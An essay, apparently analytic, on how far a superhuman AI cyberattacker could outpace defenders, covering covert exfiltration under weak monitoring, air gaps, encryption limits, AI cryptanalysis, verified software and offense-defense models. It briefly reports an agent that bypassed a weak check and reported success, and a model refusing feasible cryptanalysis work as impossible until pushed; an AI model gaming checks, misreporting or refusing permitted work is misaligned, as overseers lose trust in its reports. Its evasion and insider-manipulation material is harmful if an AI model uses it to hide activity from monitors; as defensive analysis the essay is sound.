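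The law, as modelled in 2012, assumes that the sender and receiver already share a long enough secret, and that the warden only listens, knows when a message might be sent and knows exactly how the noise behaves. Real networks differ from this model in ways that mostly favour the attacker. A warden who doesn't know when to look has to search a longer period, which lets the sender hide more. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) lists conditions under which the number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to n, including a warden who is unsure about the channel and an accomplice who adds noise. Soltani and colleagues found the same proportional growth when a sender hides information in the timing of existing packets instead of adding new ones.

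Calder's watchers are much further from the ideal warden. Suppose the company's daily uploads vary by 10 GB for reasons nobody tracks, and the average drifts from month to month. Someone who monitors only the totals probably won't notice an extra 1 GB a day, which is enough to copy out all 20 GB of designs in 20 days. Watching for longer would expose the theft in the mathematical model, but it wouldn't here because the watchers don't know what the average should be.

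Intelligence can make a large difference here. The 2015 review describes ways to hide messages in files such as images, where the amount hidden can grow in proportion to file size if the sender has a good enough statistical model of ordinary files. Similarly, an attacker who understood Calder's normal traffic better than its defenders did could send far more than the square-root law allows. The law assumes a defender who knows exactly what normal traffic looks like, and few defenders have that knowledge.

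### Reaching a system with no connection

If Calder disconnected its engineering server from every network, an attacker would have to reach it through people, its supply chain or its physical emissions. Stuxnet showed that attackers can cross such a gap, but crossing it is slow. Suppose the only way in is a laptop that a technician connects to the server every 30 days. Ten exchanges, each depending on the one before, would then take 300 days, compared with 1.6 seconds over 16,000 km of fibre. To avoid that wait, the attacker has to send in a program that can handle whatever it finds without further instructions, and a more intelligent attacker could probably write a better one.

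A supply-chain attack has to wait for the target to install the tampered part or software. Calder installs updates slowly, which helps attackers who use old flaws but would delay a supply-chain attack. Emissions, such as the faint radio waves from a screen or cable, can leak information but usually don't give an outsider a way in. They also weaken quickly with distance. In open air, a receiver 100 metres away gets a hundredth of the power it would get at 10 metres. Better analysis can recover weaker signals, but somebody still has to put a receiver nearby.

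People are often the easiest way in, and the risk grows with the number who have access. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the staff at the leading American AI company secretly pass information to a rival state, willingly or under coercion. If employees' loyalties are independent, the chance of at least one such person is 99% among 1,000 employees and 39% among 100. An AI system that was unusually good at persuading or blackmailing people could raise the share of such people. At 2%, the chance among 100 employees would be 87%. Isolating a system from networks therefore protects it much less against an attacker who is good at manipulating people.

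Physical processes set a firmer limit. Suppose an attacker takes over a waterworks that uses Calder's pumps and tries to drain a reservoir of 20,000 cubic metres. If the pumps can move 500 cubic metres an hour, draining it takes 40 hours, however well the attacker understands the pumps. The operators have that long to notice and shut off the power by hand. The attacker might look for a faster way to do damage, but any method would take some minimum time that depends on the machinery.

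Organisations are slow too, though less predictably. If Calder approves large payments only on Fridays, a fraudster may have to wait until Friday. A persuasive enough message might get an exception, so this limit, unlike the speed of a pump, depends partly on the attacker's skill.

### Connected targets and small messages

Most valuable targets are connected to networks because their owners need them to be. Calder's engineers work from home, and a bank can't process payments on a disconnected system. Against such targets, these limits still allow an attacker to far outperform people. A thousand exchanges across the world take under three minutes, about a tenth of criminals' average breakout time of 29 minutes.

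An attack also needs very little data to begin. Slammer was 376 bytes long, and a random 12-character password contains about 79 bits of information. At 7.6 Mbit/s, either would reach Calder's network in less than a millisecond, plus the delay in the cable. Bandwidth and distance therefore do little to protect a connected company from an attacker who knows which bytes to send.

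## What limits do mathematics and computation set?

System owners use encryption to keep attackers from learning which bytes to send. Mathematics limits what any attacker, human or AI, can do against encryption, but most of these limits depend on an assumption that could be false.

| Protection | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| One-time pad | A random, secret key that is as long as the message and never used again |
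| Nearly all other encryption | Certain mathematical problems being as hard as they seem |
| Software with a mathematical proof | The machine behaving as the proof assumes, and the proof covering the right property |

### Encryption that no computer can break

In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that the *one-time pad*, a method of encryption, is unbreakable. The sender adds a random key to the message letter by letter and never uses that key again. If an attacker intercepts five encrypted letters, one key would turn them into PUMPS, another into VALVE, and every other five-letter sequence has its own key too. All these keys are equally likely, so the attacker learns only the length of the message, even with unlimited intelligence and computing power.

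Shannon also proved that this kind of security needs a key at least as long as the message. Before Calder Pumps could send 20 GB of designs this way, it would have to deliver 20 GB of key in secret, perhaps by courier. Reusing a key to avoid this work is dangerous. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

Nearly all other encryption uses a short key, typically 128 or 256 bits, to protect any amount of data. Usually only one key turns the encrypted data into something sensible, so an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying them all. The data is safe only because finding the key takes too long, and nobody has proved that there is no fast way to find it. A general proof would settle the open question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

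### The energy needed to try every key

Trying every key has a minimum cost in energy. By *Landauer's principle*, a computer that erases one bit of information gives off at least

k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Suppose, generously to the attacker, that trying a key erases only one bit. Trying all the 128-bit keys then takes at least

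2^128 × 2.9 × 10^−21 ≈ 9.8 × 10^17 joules,

or about 270 terawatt-hours (TWh), just under 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. A large state could pay for that. For 256-bit keys the minimum is about 3.3 × 10^56 joules, which is the Sun's entire output for some 2.7 × 10^22 years, or two trillion times the age of the universe.

Real computers use far more energy than this minimum. An efficient Bitcoin-mining machine uses about 1.5 × 10^−11 joules for each comparably simple calculation, roughly five billion times the minimum. At that rate, trying every 128-bit key would use all the world's electricity for about 45 million years. The inefficiency of computers, rather than a law of physics, therefore protects a 128-bit key from this attack.

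The minimum also isn't absolute, because Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information. In 1973 the IBM physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by running its steps backwards to clear its memory. Nobody has built a reversible computer that could run a search like this, and even a billion of them, each trying 10^18 keys a second, would need more than 10^42 years to try every 256-bit key.

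Quantum computers could search with fewer steps. *Grover's algorithm* finds one key among N in about 0.79 × √N steps, so a 128-bit key would take about 1.4 × 10^19 steps. But the steps must run in sequence, and dividing the keys among M machines makes the search only √M times as fast. At a microsecond per step, which is very optimistic, one machine would take about 460,000 years. A hundred machines would take 46,000 years, and finishing within a year would take around 210 billion machines. A 256-bit key would take one machine nearly 10^25 years. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only test keys.

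### Ideas that beat brute force

Attackers know how the cipher works, so they can also look for patterns in it instead of only testing keys. RSA, a public-key method used across the internet, often uses 2,048-bit keys. The best known attack on an ordinary computer factors a large number instead of trying keys, and takes only about 2^112 operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). If each operation used Landauer's minimum energy, the whole attack would take about four hours' output from a large power station. The energy bound therefore does not protect RSA, and nobody has proved that no faster attack exists.

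A superior mathematician might therefore break a cipher that brute force never could, though the chances probably depend on the type of cipher. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a key, as deliberately messy and hard to untangle. Public-key encryption needs tidier mathematics, with a hidden shortcut for whoever holds the private key. Only a handful of suitable mathematical problems are in use, and Green thinks too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

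### What AI systems have found

The most consequential AI results have also come from public-key mathematics. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that two years of expert review had missed. Using it halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, recovering a key now takes about 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, a reduction by a factor of 67 million. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, supervised by a researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. Recovering larger HAWK keys is still impractical.

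The HAWK attack doesn't look like the work of a qualitatively superior attacker. Green points out that it combines well-known tools, applied more thoroughly than people had managed. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. If two routes were open, a few more human specialists might well have found one.

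Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. AES scrambles its input in at least ten rounds, and the attack works on a weakened version with seven. It requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of data chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion blocks a second. Since nobody can run the attack, Green doubts how real the improvement is. Mythos Preview found the improvement in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

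Attacks that someone can run are better evidence. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 191 tasks based mostly on schemes that had failed to win NIST competitions. (Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic.) The models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks, though they may have remembered some of those attacks. Of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. For one of these, SpoC, two models independently recovered the entire 128-bit key after the same two queries. They found a design flaw that let them avoid trying every key, which would have taken at least 270 TWh of energy. Many of these schemes dropped out early and attracted little scrutiny, so the results show much more about neglected ciphers than about AES.

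*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen practical results on weakened versions of AES-based hashing and of SHA-3, a standard hash function. One result solves a public challenge, open for fifteen years, to find two messages with the same 160-bit fingerprint after six rounds. A plain search would take about 2^80 attempts. The full SHA-3 standard isn't in danger, because it has 24 rounds and a larger internal state. The paper is a preview, but anyone can check the central claim by computing the two fingerprints. Model fees for all thirteen results came to less than $1,000, not counting the computing needed to run the attacks.

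In both projects, the models' first obstacle was giving up too soon. Mythos Preview initially refused to work on AES because it considered the task impossible, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. Liu and colleagues found that models often abandon an approach once a published paper describes it as blocked, so they built a system that pushes agents to question such claims and has other agents check the results. Some of the remaining gap between AI systems and the best cryptographers may therefore come from models giving up early, which is easier to fix than a lack of insight.

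On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published the result that alarmed people most, in four papers on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two recent NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems that are supposed to be hard even for quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that is much faster than earlier ones on sufficiently large versions of some of these problems.

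An attack that is faster for "sufficiently large" lattices may be slower at the sizes actually used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old attack takes 2^(n/2) operations for a lattice of size n, and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 operations and the new one 2^1024. At n = 8,192, the new attack is faster, taking 2^2704 operations instead of 2^4096, but it is still impossible to carry out. Both standards keep n at 256 and gain strength in another way.

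The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would actually take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives a similar figure, apparently by mistake, as the number of qubits, the units of quantum memory. The group consists of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). It expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether it will ever become more efficient than existing ones. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

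A footnote in the group's statement may matter more in the long run. It mentions new attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many theorists had relied on this conjecture, which held that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The attacks take only slightly less than exponential time and don't threaten any standard. But the refutation shows that an AI company can overturn an assumption about which problems are hard, and most encryption depends on such assumptions.

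The public record may also be incomplete. Two days after Anthropic's release, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed on "something" important that he couldn't yet describe. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA and two other American agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", which doesn't rule out a threat that is narrow or a few years off. Rumours also circulated that week that a laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA, but Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reports that nobody had found a practical break.

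### How large a quantum computer RSA can withstand

Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, could break RSA, but no quantum computer yet built can run it at the scale required. It finds a hidden repeating pattern in the arithmetic behind RSA and elliptic curves, the other main kind of public-key encryption in use. Nobody knows of a similar pattern in AES, where quantum attackers have only Grover's algorithm or something close to it. But two computers often use public-key encryption to agree on an AES key, so an attacker who breaks the public-key step can read the data without breaking AES.

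Estimates of the machine required have fallen quickly:

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Several days |
| 2026, "Pinnacle" design | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| 2026, neutral atoms | RSA-2048 | About 13,000 | Several days |
| October 2026, cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
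| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

The 2019 figure comes from *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). The figures for May 2025 and for neutral atoms come from a revised version of *Brace for impact* (2025). *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the running time for Pinnacle and compares it with the elliptic-curve estimate. The cat-qubit figure comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Cat qubits are built to resist one type of error.

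The rows assume different hardware, so the machine with the smallest number isn't necessarily the one engineers could build first. Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, while the elliptic-curve estimate assumes only four connections per qubit, on a flat chip. The twentyfold fall between 2019 and 2025 is the fairest measure of progress, because those two estimates rest on comparable assumptions. It came from better algorithms and error correction, which a superior mathematician could improve further.

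No one has yet built a quantum computer that can run these attacks. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* reports that current devices have hundreds to a few thousand qubits and lack the error correction that the attacks need. But an attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later if such a machine is built. If Calder's designs will still be valuable in fifteen years, the encryption that protects them today has to withstand the computers of 2041.

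### Going round the cipher

Few attackers need to wait, because most break-ins don't involve breaking encryption. Stolen passwords, faulty software and phishing account for most of Verizon's cases. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) says that it is exceedingly rare for anyone to break an established modern cipher directly, and that attackers instead use side channels, such as the time a program takes to use its key. If Calder stored its designs under a 256-bit AES key, an intruder with administrator rights on the engineering server could read them when the server decrypted them for an engineer.

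In a test for DARPA, for example, hackers broke into a small drone through a flaw in its video camera and replaced the encryption keys that protected its radio link, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The cipher still worked, but it was now using the hackers' keys, and they flew the drone back to their own base.

### No program can find every flaw

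Mathematics also limits the search for faulty code. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever leak a secret. The same is true of any other property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

To prove this, suppose a perfect checker for leaks existed. For any program P, write a new program that runs P without access to the secret and then leaks the secret. The new program leaks if and only if P finishes. Running the checker on the new program would therefore show whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

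The theorem also rules out a perfect flaw-remover. A tool that changed every flawed program and left every sound one untouched would also be a perfect flaw-finder, because a program would be flawed exactly when the tool changed it. This argument doesn't apply to a tool that may interfere with sound programs. Such a tool could, for example, refuse to run any program it can't prove safe, but it would then reject many harmless ones.

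The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program could in principle check them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far too many to go through in practice.

None of this protects Calder's login software. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in one program, and the theorem allows for a system that finds every flaw in every program anyone has written. It guarantees only that the system would fail on some possible program. Defenders have more control here than attackers because they can choose to write programs whose safety is easy to prove.

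### Software with a proof

The strongest evidence for a limit on what attackers can do comes from software of that kind. seL4 is a kernel, the central part of an operating system, which controls what every other program can access. In 2009 its designers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what a mathematical specification requires. This rules out whole classes of flaws, including the memory errors that many exploits depend on. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, more than 20 for each line of code, and a computer checked every step. Later proofs showed that seL4 can keep one program from reading or altering another's data.

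DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), using a small quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter called Little Bird. DARPA (2025) reports that a *red team*, professional testers playing the attacker, could initially take over the vehicles remotely. Engineers then rebuilt critical parts of the software with proofs, using seL4 to separate them from the rest. According to a press article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the red team then had six weeks to attack Little Bird again, with more access than real attackers could expect, and failed to disrupt the helicopter's operation.

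Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that attackers could still disturb the quadcopter's camera through an unprotected Wi-Fi connection but couldn't get from there to the flight controls or the encryption. The separation blocked the kind of route that had worked before. In August 2021, hackers at the DEF CON security conference also tried to take over the verified quadcopter and failed.

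These failures are weak evidence by themselves. One team's failure is compatible with a true success rate of up to 95%, and six weeks is not much time. The red team did have the source code and design documents, so lack of information doesn't explain its failure. But the result applies to other attackers because of the proof. If the proof's assumptions hold, even a more intelligent attacker can't do what it rules out.

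### Where proofs leave gaps

Proofs usually cover only part of a system. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. Some bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most lay where verified code met unverified code, such as the layer that read files or sent messages. Others were in the specifications and verification tools, but they found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. An attacker would therefore have had to look for flaws outside those protocols.

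AI agents now write verified software too, and their mistakes follow the same pattern. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security programs that agents wrote and proved correct. One program encoded data correctly for only one setting of a post-quantum scheme. Another passed every check even though it derived its keys with parts in the wrong order. In a third case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

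*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) covers tools that agents built to check other programs' proofs. The tools still rely on compilers and other components that are unverified, and on parsers (the code that reads the input) that no human has read. Reviewers found that the system could accept a false proof because two trusted components interpreted the same text differently. Such a flaw could be more valuable to an attacker than an ordinary bug, because defenders would have a certificate of correctness and so less reason to look there.

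AI systems can also find mistakes in proofs that people wrote. Fluri and colleagues report that Claude Mythos 5 found an attack on KINDI, an encryption scheme from an earlier NIST competition, and that the attack exposed an error in the scheme's published security proof. That proof was apparently written for human readers. A computer has checked seL4's proof, so a similar error there is much less likely, and there is no public record of an AI finding one.

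Software can still be open to attack when a proof of its security is correct. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) separates the *requirement gap*, between what people want and what they specified, from the *model gap*, between the real machine and the one the proof describes. Suppose Calder's login software came with a perfect proof that nobody can log on without a valid password. Somebody who had stolen an engineer's password could still log on, because the specification requires only that the password be valid. Spectre and Rowhammer exploit the model gap by attacking the processor and the memory chips that the software runs on.

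## How large must the gap be once defenders have AI too?

AI systems can help defenders search their own code, write patches, read logs and produce proofs that make software harder to attack. An attacker could therefore become far better than any human and still succeed less often than human attackers used to.

### Absolute and relative gaps

An attacker's *absolute gap* is its lead over past human attackers on the same targets. Its *relative gap* is its lead over the defenders it faces now.

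Suppose a top human team used to break into firms like Calder Pumps half the time. Then an AI attacker appears that is 400 rating points stronger than the team, while Calder's defences, with the help of AI, improve by 600 points. The chess rating formula gives these success rates:

| | Calder's old defences | Calder's defences with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Top human team | 50% | 3% |
| AI attacker | 91% | 24% |

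The AI attacker beats the human team in both columns, so it is superhuman. But it breaks into today's Calder about half as often as people broke into the old Calder. Its absolute gap is 400 points, and its relative gap is minus 200 points.

"Superhuman" refers to the absolute gap, but the relative gap is a better guide to Calder's chances of surviving an attack. Neither gives the number of victims. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" for several different things, including the incentive to attack, the damage done and the difficulty of an operation. If the AI attacker is cheap enough to make ten times as many attempts as the human team, a 24% success rate produces nearly five times as many break-ins, even though each attempt is less likely to succeed than the human team's.

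### Three margins

How far ahead of people would an attacker have to be for the lead to matter? There are at least three reasonable answers.

The smallest gap is a *reliable lead*, meaning any lead over the best humans that holds up over many contests. A system 50 rating points ahead would qualify, though it would win only 57% of the time, and evaluators would need nearly 400 contests to be fairly sure of detecting the lead. If only top agencies had the system, a lead this small would make little difference to a defender who already faces them.

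A *breakthrough lead* is large enough for the attacker to succeed against targets that top agencies can't breach. Its size depends on what "can't" means. Dean counts an AI company as secure against a given class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt to steal its model within two months. By that standard, a top agency would succeed at most 5% of the time. If the agency's chance is 5%, an attacker needs a lead of about 510 points over it to have a 50% chance. If the agency's chance is 0.1%, the attacker needs a lead of about 1,200 points for the same 50% chance. A 5% chance is a rather weak version of "can't", since an agency making 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

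A breakthrough lead may be observable on few targets. Dean reports that in a poll at a November 2024 workshop, 21 of 27 security professionals agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's model before 2030. Seventeen agreed that no AI company would protect its models against top states without both legal pressure and government help.

The third margin is a *decisive lead*, which is large enough to settle a conflict between two sides that both have AI. Dean has the only published number, from a poll of ten participants in an online session in January 2025. They imagined that the United States and China were sabotaging each other's AI development, and that China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day, meaning it could do half the jobs that take a top team of five a day. They then estimated the horizon the American AI would need for sabotage to gain the United States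 at least an extra month's lead within three months. Their average answer was 23.2 days.

Dean reads this as a 10- to 50-fold lead in hacking horizon. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading American company reaches the top of that range in December 2027, when its horizon is 200,000 hours and its Chinese rival's is 4,000. Its sabotage then slows the rival's research by 40%, compared with only 10% in August, when its lead is fourfold.

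The poll is very weak evidence. Its response rate was 90%, so the average probably comes from nine answers. If eight people had said 10 and one had said 129, the average would still be 23.2. Dean doesn't publish the individual answers, and the range of 10 to 50 is a judgement rather than a margin of error. Nobody had seen such a conflict, so the participants had nothing to check their guesses against.

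The question also compares only a one-day horizon with a longer one, and the same ratio might have quite different effects if the weaker side could already do jobs that take a year. Dean tentatively expects both sides to approach a "defense favoured limit" during 2028, which would make any given ratio less useful to the attacker. Gaining a month in three might decide a close race to build better AI, but it would hardly settle a war. The poll shows little more than that a few informed people expected a modest lead to be insufficient.

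### Why more investment might eventually favour defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* gives a better argument for a defence-favoured limit than the poll does. It models what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. For attacks that use software flaws, it finds that growth in investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

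*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces this result to two properties of software. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, and any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. A toy model shows how these combine. Suppose Calder's login software has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find the same share of them, independently of each other. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender hasn't found and fixed:

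| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

At first, extra searching by both sides mostly helps the attacker, because they rarely find the same flaws. Later, the defender has fixed nearly all the flaws, including most of those the attacker finds. A preprint of *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) calls this "defensive saturation".

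Saturation also limits the value of being a better attacker. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws, an attacker who also finds 99% gets in 18.0% of the time, and one who finds them all gets in 18.2% of the time. Any lead over this defender in finding flaws therefore adds at most 0.2 percentage points. If the defender finds only half the flaws, an attacker who finds them all almost always gets in.

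A qualitatively superior attacker could escape this limit by finding a kind of flaw that the defender doesn't know to look for. The defender's 99% would apply only to familiar flaws, and a single flaw of the new kind would be enough. So a lead in quality could keep its value as defenders approach saturation, even though leads in speed and information should lose much of theirs.

### What stops defenders from getting there

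In the model, a flaw disappears once the defender finds it. In reality, somebody has to write a patch and every user has to install it, which often takes weeks and sometimes far longer. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter et al., 2025) cites an average of 471 days for hospital systems. Suppose both sides find 99% of the 20 flaws, but Calder has installed only 70% of the patches. The attacker's chance of getting in rises from 18% to 99.9%. Calder would then gain much more from installing patches faster than from finding the last 1% of flaws.

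Old devices are harder to defend, because many will never receive a patch. If one of the 20 flaws is in a pump controller whose maker has gone out of business, an attacker who finds 99% of flaws has at least a 99% chance of finding one that can still be exploited. Calder couldn't patch that flaw even if it found it first, though it could put the controller on a separate network.

New code also keeps adding flaws. Suppose the login software is completely rewritten each year, and each version has 20 new flaws, each of which the maker has a 99% chance of finding and fixing before release. Each version then has an 18% chance of being released with at least one flaw, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of five versions will be. The maker does have one advantage, since it can search the code before any attacker sees it.

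Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because of these delays. They also argue that attackers can reuse defensive tools, that attackers lose little when an attack fails while a bad patch can break a working system, and that attackers can accept unreliable AI because they care more about scale. Irregular similarly argues in *Offense at Scale* that attackers can concentrate on the weakest point of a defence that has to hold everywhere.

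The argument about tools is the weakest of these. A tool that finds flaws for both sides favours neither unless something else, such as slow patching, prevents defenders from using what it finds. Attackers need only one route to work, but each route into a hardened target has several barriers. An extra barrier that stops nine attempts in ten cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts, provided the attempts are independent and the attacker doesn't learn from failures, though an AI attacker might well learn from them.

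Guo and colleagues also hypothesise that AI's randomness could lead attackers and defenders to find different flaws in the same system, so that defenders spend their effort on the wrong ones. This describes the upper half of the table well, but differences between the two sides' lists of flaws matter less as each list approaches completeness. Their long-term forecast, which is close to Garfinkel and Dafoe's, is that the balance may shift towards defenders as they remove flaws systematically and build more software with proofs. The two papers disagree much less than their headlines suggest, and the main uncertainty is how long the period that favours attackers will last.

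### AI attackers against AI defenders

Francesco Balassone and six colleagues tested AI attackers against AI defenders in a 2025 paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, which shares its main title with the paper on game-theoretic advice. In each of 23 matches on Hack The Box, two teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Defenders started with full administrator rights, while attackers knew only the target's network address.

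With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence:

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Difference from attackers' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 28.3% | |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% | Significant (p = 0.02) |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% | Not significant (p = 0.81) |
| The same, and nobody got in | 15.2% | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

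Defenders look better than attackers if patching anything counts as success, but that lead disappears if defenders also have to keep the computer working. Defending agents often broke a service by changing settings that had nothing to do with a flaw.

Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant offensive advantage, but their results don't rule one out. By the strictest standard of defence, attackers were ahead by 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points behind to 30 points ahead. Reliably detecting a true difference of 13 points would take about 150 attempts on each side. In many matches neither side achieved anything, so one side's failure can't be counted as the other's success. The researchers also couldn't always tell whether an attack had failed because of good defence or because the attacking agent had done nothing useful, and people had to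 redirect some agents.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless say that this experiment "empirically refute[s]" the case that Guo, Potter and colleagues make. Their paper shares several authors with the one by Balassone and colleagues, and Alias Robotics built the agents. A 15-minute match in which the defender can change anything immediately leaves out slow patching, one of the main reasons to expect attackers to gain. Balassone and colleagues are more careful and don't claim that their findings apply to all real operations. They propose adding staged patching and conflicts between software components to future tests, which would test the disagreement much more fairly.

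*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes similar contests, in which Alias Robotics' own model competed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 across ten computers for 20 minutes. Attacks rarely succeeded, but current attackers are much stronger than these 2025 models. In the later contests with game-theoretic advice, teams whose attacker and defender shared one map beat teams that advised the two separately by 3.7 to 1. Each team both attacked and defended, so the score doesn't show which side AI helps more.

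### Evidence from real software

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of these firms mainly with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from access. Attackers didn't have the model, so the comparison is close to a test of what happens when only defenders improve.

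The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. Flaws found by their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%.

The exploited share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to other large firms outside China. Mosk says this doesn't yet show that defenders are finding flaws attackers would otherwise have used. It may be too early to see that effect, because most of the zero-days attackers used in those months probably predate the programme. The counts are also too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, though they do rule out a doubling of attacks.

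The results show no sign that flaws were running out. By June 2026, the firms were disclosing more than four times as many a month as in 2025, whereas a defender who had found most of the flaws would find fewer each month. The results suggest that defence may be limited by how quickly flaws can be disclosed and patches installed. Vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that rate, disclosing the first month's finds would take about 21 months, and users would still have to install the patches.

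## How close do the systems of 2026 come?

Finding flaws faster than users can install patches gives an attacker an advantage over defenders, but it doesn't show that the attacker is better than the best human attackers. None of the main evaluations of 2026 tested elite human attackers on the same targets as an AI system, so they mostly compare AI systems with each other. They suggest that the strongest systems find flaws, build exploits and move through unmonitored networks much faster and more cheaply than people. But they provide no good evidence that any system can do something people couldn't do with enough time, staff and information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still fails to avoid detection about half the time.

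### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave several pieces of evidence for rating Astra as Critical, starting with its score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI reports as 100%. This benchmark contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs on web pages. According to Epoch AI, the model reads a description of each flaw and tries to gain 16 ranked capabilities with the usual protections switched on. The highest is the ability to run any code.

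Browsers run V8 inside a *sandbox*, a barrier meant to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the machine. ExploitBench gives full marks for running code inside the sandbox, so a perfect score doesn't require taking over the computer. The flaws it uses were also public, so Astra's training data may have included some of them or their fixes.

OpenAI was also worried about memorization, so it built a second test set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. OpenAI says Astra exploited these flaws to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, while generating far fewer tokens. This makes memorization a much less likely explanation, but the test still compares only two of OpenAI's own models.

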